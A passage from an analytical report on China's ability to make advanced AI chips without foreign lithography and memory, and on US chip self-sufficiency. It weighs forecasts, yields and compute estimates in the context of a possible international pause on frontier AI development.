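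The restrictions kept all EUV machines out of China, but they came too late to stop Chinese fabs from building a large stockpile of DUV machines, the next-best kind. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more.

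### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC makes its best chips by multiple patterning on ASML's immersion machines. Its most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million.

Some people have doubted that SMIC was making N+3 chips in volume. American Affairs reported rumours in China that any real 5 nm production was secretly coming from TSMC through third parties. As of early 2026, no teardown of a Chinese product had clearly shown a 5 nm chip made by SMIC at commercial scale. Later sources treat the process as real. Tom's Hardware says Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses N+3. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, also uses it and that the next one, the 960, will too. Part of the disagreement may be about labels,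 because Epoch AI classes N+3 as a 7 nm process while others call it 5 nm.

SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser. Epoch AI expects N+5 to follow by about 2031, but thinks TSMC will keep roughly a twofold lead as it moves to newer nodes. David Dai of Bernstein, a broker, is more pessimistic. He says in the Hindustan Times article that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. The two views are fairly close, since 20 percent is a small gain by industry standards.

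Yield is also a problem. According to the same article, industry insiders estimate that about 40 percent of the advanced chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent. If SMIC gets half the density and half the yield, it needs about four times as many wafers as TSMC for the same number of working transistors. This calculation is rough because yield depends on chip size, which the insiders' estimate doesn't specify. Each wafer also spends longer in the lithography machines, so the lack of EUV limits both the number and quality of AI chips China can make.

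### Home-built DUV machines

China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines. In July 2026, Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, the Reuters report as carried by The Straits Times, says Aishengna absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, SMEE and the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna had delivered the first five by 30 July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

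ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. The Chinese machine reportedly prints patterns for 28 nm chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with several exposures. But Aishengna hasn't shown it publicly or disclosed its speed or alignment accuracy, and a machine with poor alignment would be little use for repeated exposures. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier version with an ASML model that went on sale in 2008. Tom's Hardware also reports that many critical parts come from Japan, so the Japanese government could still slow production, and the target of 20 machines looks optimistic.

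Until recently, Chinese fabs had little interest in domestic lithography machines. SMEE has sold hardly any of its DUV machines for 90 nm chips, and a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use homegrown lithography machines in a fab. This held Chinese toolmakers back, because they need data from real production to find and fix faults. ASML, by contrast, developed its EUV machines with close help from TSMC, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML.

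Export controls now give SMIC a reason to test even a mediocre Chinese machine if it can't buy enough from ASML. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has also required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Aishengna should therefore have customers, though it will probably need years of production to make its machines reliable.

### The EUV prototype

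Potkin also found that China had built a prototype EUV machine. A team that included former ASML engineers reverse-engineered ASML's machines in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and finished the prototype in early 2025. Huawei coordinates the wider programme, which involves thousands of engineers. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. It generates EUV light but had not made a working chip when Potkin reported on it, and apparently still hadn't by the summer of 2026.

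ASML's machines create EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a very hot plasma. Tom's Hardware describes two Chinese efforts to make this light. A team led by Lin Nan, who used to work at ASML, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a different method to produce about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. All else being equal, a source with a sixth of the power would expose about a sixth as many wafers an hour.

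The optics may be a bigger obstacle. Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors for ASML, and Potkin's sources say the prototype lags mainly because its builders have struggled to obtain anything comparable. A research institute in Changchun improved the optics enough to get the machine running in early 2025, but they still need a lot of refinement.

The builders also lack a reliable supply of parts. They salvaged components from older ASML machines and used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. They bought other components second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them to learn how they work. Second-hand parts may be enough for a prototype, but China couldn't rely on them to build dozens of machines a year.

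The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. These claims come from anonymous sources. American Affairs cites the Reuters investigation as an example of unreliable reporting on Huawei's chip network, though it doesn't say the prototype is fictional.

Chinese researchers are also exploring other ways to make EUV light. The best-known is a particle accelerator designed at Tsinghua University, which would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. It could eventually be a much more powerful light source, but it is still an academic project and wouldn't solve the problem with the mirrors.

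### How long China might need

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. Most outside forecasts in 2026 assume that China will also need many years to get from a prototype to commercial production.

UBS, a Swiss bank, estimates from patents for light sources and lasers that China is about where ASML was in 2004 and won't have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Its analysts are more optimistic about immersion DUV machines, which they expect China to produce in high volume within two to five years, as TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reported in September. Patents could understate the progress of a secret programme, but the ones UBS studied contain little about mirrors, where China seems weakest.

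The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate when China could produce 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and TSMC first used EUV for 5 nm production 23 years later, in 2020. The same interval would give 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, or 2044 if it began in 2021. The project also compares China's prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm production. That comparison gives 2037 to 2039.

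| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Potkin | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Potkin's sources | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic DUV and pre-commercial EUV | 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion DUV | 2028 to 2031 |
| UBS | A viable EUV machine | After 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Domestic DUV making 7 nm chips commercially | 2032 to 2038 |
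| AI Futures Project | Domestic EUV making 5 nm chips commercially | 2037 to 2044 |

These forecasts use different milestones, so they disagree less than they seem to. A prototype could make a few chips in 2030 and still be many years from running all day in a commercial fab. The AI Futures Project considers ASML's own machines "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, says in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a one-off demonstration is possible but high-volume manufacturing within a decade is unlikely.

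China might develop EUV machines faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked. ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, for example, and China can skip that step. It can also steal trade secrets, and the state will pay for development that has no early commercial return. Existing AI systems could help with software and simulation, even during a pause. On the other hand, Zeiss and ASML's laser supplier, Trumpf, were already world leaders before they worked on EUV, and most of their Chinese counterparts aren't. SMIC is also a less experienced partner than TSMC.

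China seems unlikely to make EUV machines at scale before the mid-2030s, but it could plausibly have useful numbers of domestic DUV machines by the early 2030s. A ban on EUV sales would therefore probably remain effective throughout a five-year pause that began soon. It might not remain effective throughout the pause in Plan A, which wouldn't start until 2035.

### Other tools, photoresist and state money

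China has done much better with the rest of the equipment. Domestic companies supplied 35 percent of what Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association that Tom's Hardware reports. Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is lower, at just over a quarter. The share varies a lot between steps:

| Product | Purpose | Chinese suppliers' share |
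|---|---|---|
| Deposition tools | Add thin layers of material | Over 40% |
| Etching tools | Remove material to form the pattern | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement tools | Find defects and check sizes | 25% |
| Lithography machines | Print the pattern | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | Records the pattern on the wafer | Under 1% |

Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by sales in 2025. YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. These gains also help SMIC get more out of its DUV machines, because multiple patterning needs many extra rounds of deposition and etching.

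Even with a high average share of Chinese equipment and materials, a fab can still depend on foreign suppliers, because a wafer has to pass through every step and one missing machine or chemical can stop production. The photoresist figure from James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, is important because fabs use photoresist continuously and it usually keeps for only months, so they can't stockpile many years' supply. Most of it comes from Japan, and Chinese companies have barely begun research on the kinds needed for EUV.

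Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's national chip investment fund, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and lithography is one of its targets. In late 2025 the government launched another fund meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan for technologies including chips and AI, with investments lasting 15 to 20 years. Chinese fabs also give Chinese toolmakers a large home market. Goldman Sachs expects the fabs' equipment spending to rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028.

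The government has had more trouble spending the money well. American Affairs reports that the Big Fund has paid out its third phase slowly after earlier corruption scandals, and that its backers in the industry ministry worry about Huawei's influence over the sector. TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (March 2026) described an article in which the leaders of several Chinese chip companies called their own industry "small, fragmented and weak". They said China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers and optics but still struggled to combine them in one machine, and they wanted a national effort to build a Chinese ASML by 2030. The merger of lithography teams at Aishengna looks like a step toward such an effort.

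American Affairs concludes that the US strategy of controlling a few critical technologies has failed, because Chinese fabs would have kept using better foreign tools if the United States had let them. This seems right for etching and deposition, but it is premature for lithography. SMIC's chips still have half the transistor density of TSMC's, and Potkin's sources on the Chinese side say the restrictions have slowed the country's progress for years.

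### Servicing the machines China already has

China makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines, which need spare parts, software and regular adjustment to stay accurate. American toolmakers already can't service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. If they stopped, SMIC's output would probably fall over time as machines drifted out of alignment or broke down, though it is unclear how quickly. Chinese fabs have been preparing by hiring independent engineers and collecting parts on the grey market.

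The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, was meant to close this gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. In its original form it would also have stopped foreign companies from servicing machines at SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. If the Netherlands and Japan didn't adopt similar rules, the United States would apply its own to their companies.

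By early December the bill had not become law, but congressional leaders had weakened it and agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that companies would need US permission to service restricted machines, instead of being banned from servicing them. The effect would depend on how often the administration granted permission. The permission requirement could be useful in negotiations over a pause, because the United States could allow servicing while China complied and stop it if China cheated. Few other restrictions would affect chips that China can already make.

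That leverage would depend on the Dutch government, which has called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the issue with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X that opposes the bill, points out that the Dutch have cooperated before without such a law, as when they took over licensing of the two older immersion models in 2024. The newsletter says the Senate version would give allies 150 days to comply, with a possible 90-day extension, and the House version would give them 240 days.

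Critics also argue that the bill would deprive ASML and other toolmakers of Chinese sales that help pay for their research, and that it would speed up China's own programme. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data. YMTC's experience gives this worry some support, because the company found Chinese replacements within a few years of losing American equipment and servicing. But YMTC could buy Chinese etching and deposition tools that already worked fairly well, while SMIC has no comparable substitute for ASML's machines yet.

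Whether tighter controls now would help a later pause depends on when the pause begins. If it began in 2027 or 2028, a ban on new DUV machines would leave China with fewer machines and few domestic replacements. If it began in the mid-2030s, China would have had most of a decade to develop replacements, so much of the delay that a pause would need might already have passed.

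## How many AI chips China can make on its own

China already makes AI chips with its existing DUV machines, but these chips are weaker and fewer than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, will produce about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and less than 4 percent as much compute.

### From wafers to compute

A fab prints many copies of a processor on each wafer and cuts them apart. Each piece is a die, and many AI chips combine two dies with memory in one package. The number of chips a country can make in a year is roughly:

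chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The supply of memory limits how many AI chips China can make, because a processor is useless without it. The total compute from these chips is the number of finished chips multiplied by the performance of each. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

Yield depends heavily on die size, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

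yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI works through an example with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70 percent of the dies work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. At the same defect density, the two designs compare as follows:

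| | 665 mm² dies (910C) | 400 mm² dies (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Wafers a month for 1.5 million chips a year | About 18,000 | About 5,000 |

Shrinking the dies gives Huawei about three and a half times as many chips from each wafer. Each chip contains less silicon, but the total working silicon still roughly doubles. Huawei would gain less on a more mature process. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yields would be 51 percent for the larger dies and 67 percent for the smaller ones.

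Epoch AI thinks yield probably explains the change, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The 70 percent figure is an assumption, but the 35 percent yield it implies for the 950 is close to the 40 percent that industry insiders give for advanced Chinese chips.

SMIC seems to have enough wafer capacity for this. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips need some of that capacity, but 5,000 wafers a month would be a small part of the total.

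SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, while TSMC needs about three months for similar processes. Much of the capacity SMIC adds in 2026 will therefore not produce finished chips until 2027.

### Whether SMIC's best process suits AI chips

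Analysts have disagreed about whether SMIC can make AI chips on its N+3 process. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was made on N+3. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that the process would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. These are much larger than phone chips, so too few would work. Epoch AI, however, says Huawei makes its Ascend 950 AI chip on N+3.

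Huawei's smaller dies may explain most of this disagreement. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) said that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. Epoch AI attributes essentially this design to the 950. TechInsights' original objection still partly applies, because a 400 mm² die is almost three times the size of the phone processor in Epoch AI's example. By the formula above, doubling the defect density to 0.52 would cut the 950's yield from 35 percent to about 12 percent. Huawei would then need about 14,000 wafers a month to make 1.5 million chips, which would be expensive but within SMIC's forecast capacity.

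### Why memory runs out first

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much harder for China to replace than processor wafers. The United States has barred the three large HBM makers from selling it to China since December 2024. Huawei has relied partly on foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

This shortage has affected the design of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 breaks down by memory supply:

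| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor. Huawei intends the PR for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. The DT has two and a half times the PR's memory bandwidth, which it needs for writing the answer, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new piece of text.

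Huawei's 1.5 million chips would supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million would supply about 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects its output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This figure leaves out the 950PR, so it somewhat understates what China could make alone. The chips in the table that probably have Chinese memory total 990,000, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

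The estimate for Chinese HBM may itself be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. The memory maker CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a fairly recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. Epoch AI's estimate also includes some HBM from XMC, a smaller company that has been building a production line since early 2024 but has not confirmed any output.

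The same Tom's Hardware article says that Huawei's card based on the 950PR has HBM. Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that it uses cheaper memory. Huawei uses its own brand names for its memory and doesn't say who makes it, which may explain the confusion. If the 950PR does have Chinese HBM, China's HBM supply is much larger than Epoch AI thinks.

### Why weak chips matter more later

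CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the capacity it devotes to HBM to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. As that happens, the main cause of Huawei's disadvantage should shift from the supply of memory to the performance of its processors. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
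|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory than in computing power, and Nvidia's processors are improving faster. The Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old. On the low-precision arithmetic now common for running models, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as powerful as the 950, and the gap between the companies' best chips should widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

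Huawei plans to double the computing power of its chips in each of the next two generations. Because SMIC's lithography limits how many transistors fit on a die, most of that improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies bring back the yield problem. Huawei also plans to start stacking processor dies in its AI chips in 2030, but Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors made on a much better process in 2028. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

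Huawei has since moved up the launch of one chip, the Ascend 960DT. It will launch in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than planned, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. An earlier launch helps with performance, but Huawei will still need HBM for every 960DT it sells.

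Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Even then, Huawei's output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Other estimates of Chinese output

Published estimates of Chinese chip production vary widely, partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. Two of the estimates below, a cautious forecast from J.P. Morgan and another from SemiAnalysis, appear in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports Huawei's own plans, as described to Bloomberg. The shipment count by the research firm IDC comes from Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

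| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei chips, 2026 | 1.5 million |
| IDC | Huawei chips shipped, first half of 2026 | 572,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | Huawei dies, 2026 | Up to 1.6 million |
| J.P. Morgan | Large dies made in China for Huawei, 2026 | 800,000 to 850,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Dies SMIC could make for Huawei, last quarter of 2026 | Over 5 million |

At two dies per chip, Bloomberg's figure works out to about 800,000 chips and J.P. Morgan's to a little over 400,000. Both figures date from 2025. J.P. Morgan assumes dies of about 700 square millimetres, so its figure probably understates how many smaller dies SMIC can make. SemiAnalysis assumes that SMIC gives half its advanced capacity to Huawei, and it doesn't account for the memory shortage, so its figure is best read as an upper limit.

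IDC's count is the most useful check because it covers chips that Huawei shipped. To reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That is possible, since the 950DT was not due until the last quarter, but the estimate looks slightly high.

The four largest Chinese suppliers after Huawei together shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, by IDC's figures. UBS expects all Chinese designers together to ship 3.7 million chips in 2027, 5.5 million in 2028 and 10.4 million in 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*. If each chip shipped in 2028 were as powerful as Huawei's next generation, at about one H100-equivalent, the total would be 5.5 million H100-equivalents. That is over five times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei if it could use only Chinese HBM, but only 5 or 6 percent of what Nvidia might produce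 that year.

A report from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates lower Chinese chip output than UBS does. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, selling China 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so this implies that Chinese factories will make fewer than 3 million H100-equivalents a year until then.

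These forecasts differ, but each predicts that China will be short of chips for at least two more years. UBS expects supply to be 20 to 30 percent below Chinese demand in both 2027 and 2028. It thinks the shortages of HBM and advanced fab capacity will ease from 2028 and largely end by 2030, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】瑞銀證券：中國國產AI加速卡市場2030年或達約2萬億元* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu has also admitted that the company can't meet even Chinese demand, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

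### Three standards of self-sufficiency

Whether China can make enough AI chips on its own depends on whether the goal is to produce some at home, to train a frontier-class model, or to match the United States in total compute.

China already meets the lowest standard of self-sufficiency, because SMIC makes AI processors and Chinese companies can supply memory for many of them. But SMIC uses Dutch machines and mostly Japanese photoresist, so China can't yet make these processors with only its own equipment and materials. Ryu Yongwook, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, was referring to this broader self-sufficiency when he told DW that China was "nowhere near it" (DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026)).

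Training a frontier-class model is harder to judge, because leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. The table shows how long training runs of three sizes would take on one year's production of Huawei chips, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM and every chip worked on the same run at 40 percent of the chip's top speed. Frontier models of a few years ago were trained with about 10^26 FLOP. The last row uses the midpoint of the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that Huawei makes in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030.

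| One year's production | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (0.12 million H100-equivalents) | 24 days | 8 months | 6.5 years |
| 2028 (1 million) | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 2030, optimistic (15 million) | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

No country would put all its chips into one training run, and developers also need compute for experiments and for serving users. But China would still have its chips from earlier years. The 950PR could probably help too, since the first stage of training involves a lot of calculation for each piece of data moved. It would be less useful for the later stages, in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results.

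Chinese developers may also struggle to use these chips efficiently. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei's chip-design subsidiary says the software has become less of a barrier over the past 18 months, and DeepSeek has since released tools that make Ascend chips easier to use. Huawei is strong at connecting many chips, and systems of up to 8,192 are due at the end of 2026, but links between distant chips can become congested.

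*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek wants to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. The source is weak, but the number is plausible because it is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At 40 percent of top speed, the chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks or 10^27 in about a year.

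China therefore probably already has enough domestically made chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the software works, it could plausibly manage 10^27 in 2027 or 2028 and 10^28 around 2029 or 2030. Those runs might still fall short of the frontier if American developers kept going. But if the Americans paused and China refused to, the frontier would stop moving, and China could reach it with far fewer chips than it would need to win a race.

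China is far from matching the United States' total supply of AI chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 percent as much as Nvidia, even if Nvidia's production stopped growing in 2028. Other American companies also supply AI chips. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to account for only a third of the 26 million AI chips that companies will ship worldwide in 2027, with Google supplying more than 8 million and Amazon more than 3 million, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*.

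Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told DW that China might need "a decade or so" to catch up. Forecasts for Chinese EUV machines also suggest that China is unlikely to match American output before the late 2030s. China has an advantage in electricity, since it should have plenty of spare generating capacity to run less efficient chips.

But a country can put a pause at risk without matching its rival's output. In Gan's model, a pause holds for only 2.5 months if the follower has about 18 percent of the leader's compute. China could approach that share in the early 2030s if its memory makers did very well and a treaty froze American chip production but not China's.

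### Why the gap in models is smaller

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. In September 2026, Trump put the American lead at a year or more. That is only a politician's estimate, but a lead of about a year would be much shorter than the three to four years that separate Huawei's chips from Nvidia's. Chinese models are also widely used. DW cites a TrendForce estimate that they had about 15 percent of the world market by late 2025, although low prices explain some of that.

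The main reason is probably that Chinese developers don't rely on Chinese chips. According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, more than Huawei did. Chinese companies also use American chips abroad, by building data centres there or renting computing power over the internet. Nvidia reports that Chinese customers provide only 2.2 percent of its revenue, but DIGITIMES estimates that China's true share of its data-centre business is 15 to 25 percent when smuggling, overseas data centres and remote rental are included. If China's share of the computing power Nvidia sells matches that share of revenue, China would get 3.5 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026, at least four times what Huawei makes.

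A large gap in compute also means a fairly short delay, because training methods keep improving. According to an estimate in the draft superintelligence treaty, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A country with a twenty-fifth of its rival's compute would then need about three years to match its rival's current models, even if it never added a chip. If its compute also doubled every year, it would need less than two. A fivefold gap may be closer to the real one once foreign chips are included, and it would mean a delay of 18 months without added compute, or 11 months if compute doubled every year. This calculation is crude, but it gives a lag similar to the one Trump described. It assumes that good methods reach both countries, which has mostly been true while researchers publish their work.

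Concentrating its chips would also help China, because a developer doesn't need most of its country's compute to train one good model. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that DeepSeek could catch up much faster if China put its best chips in a few places.

The gap between American and Chinese models would probably widen if China had to depend on its own chips. The US export rules of November 2026 are an early test of this. They require licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and make data centres report who rents their computing power. DIGITIMES expects the rules to start affecting orders in the first quarter of 2027. If the rules work, Chinese developers will lose much of their access to new American chips that year. UBS doesn't expect the shortage of Chinese chips to start easing until later.

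## Whether the United States could make its own chips if cut off

American companies design most AI chips, but they depend on Taiwan to make and package them. In July 2026, TSMC's factory in Arizona produced its first processors for the GB300, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, and TSMC then flew them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026). The United States can therefore make advanced AI processors, but it can't yet package many of them into finished chips.

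A war or blockade could close Taiwan's chip factories, or China could stop selling minerals to the United States. If the United States refused to join a pause, its allies could also stop supplying it. That seems unlikely, but it would be the closest equivalent to the restrictions the United States and its allies now place on China.

### Fabs on American soil

TSMC is by far the most important maker of AI processors in the United States. It has pledged $265 billion for Arizona, where its fabs are at very different stages:

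| TSMC's Arizona fabs | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Installing equipment; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm or better | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the third and fourth fabs, and Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call gives the date for the second. TSMC had planned to open the second fab in 2028 but brought it forward because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The company began building a fifth phase in December.

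Even the first fab could make enough dies for 3.5 million two-die AI chips a year, or about 60 percent of Nvidia's expected total for 2026. TSMC originally planned for the fab to make 20,000 wafers a month, and a wafer fits about 65 large AI dies of about 800 square millimetres each. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula used earlier for Huawei's chips gives 29 working dies per wafer.

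Most of that capacity seems to go to phone chips. The 100 million chips in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) are for Apple alone. If they average 100 square millimetres, they take up about 14,000 wafers a month. In an emergency the US government could put AI chips first, but this would cause a severe shortage of phones. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would have to wait for the second fab, because they use a 3 nm process.

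Intel and Samsung also have American fabs. Intel began volume production on 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona in late 2025, but mostly for its own processors. It has delayed its first fab in Ohio until at least 2030. Samsung is building a 2 nm fab in Taylor, Texas, and agreed in 2025 to make AI chips there for Tesla.

Neither could quickly take over Nvidia's orders, because engineers have to adapt a chip's design to each manufacturer's process. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that changing chipmaker takes about five years, though he has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving. A government in a crisis could probably shorten the process by accepting worse yields, but not to a few months.

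### Packaging and memory

Packaging is the weakest part of the American chip supply chain. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that in July, TSMC was still sending every Arizona-made die for Nvidia's Blackwell generation to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC is short of packaging capacity even in Taiwan, and TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth.

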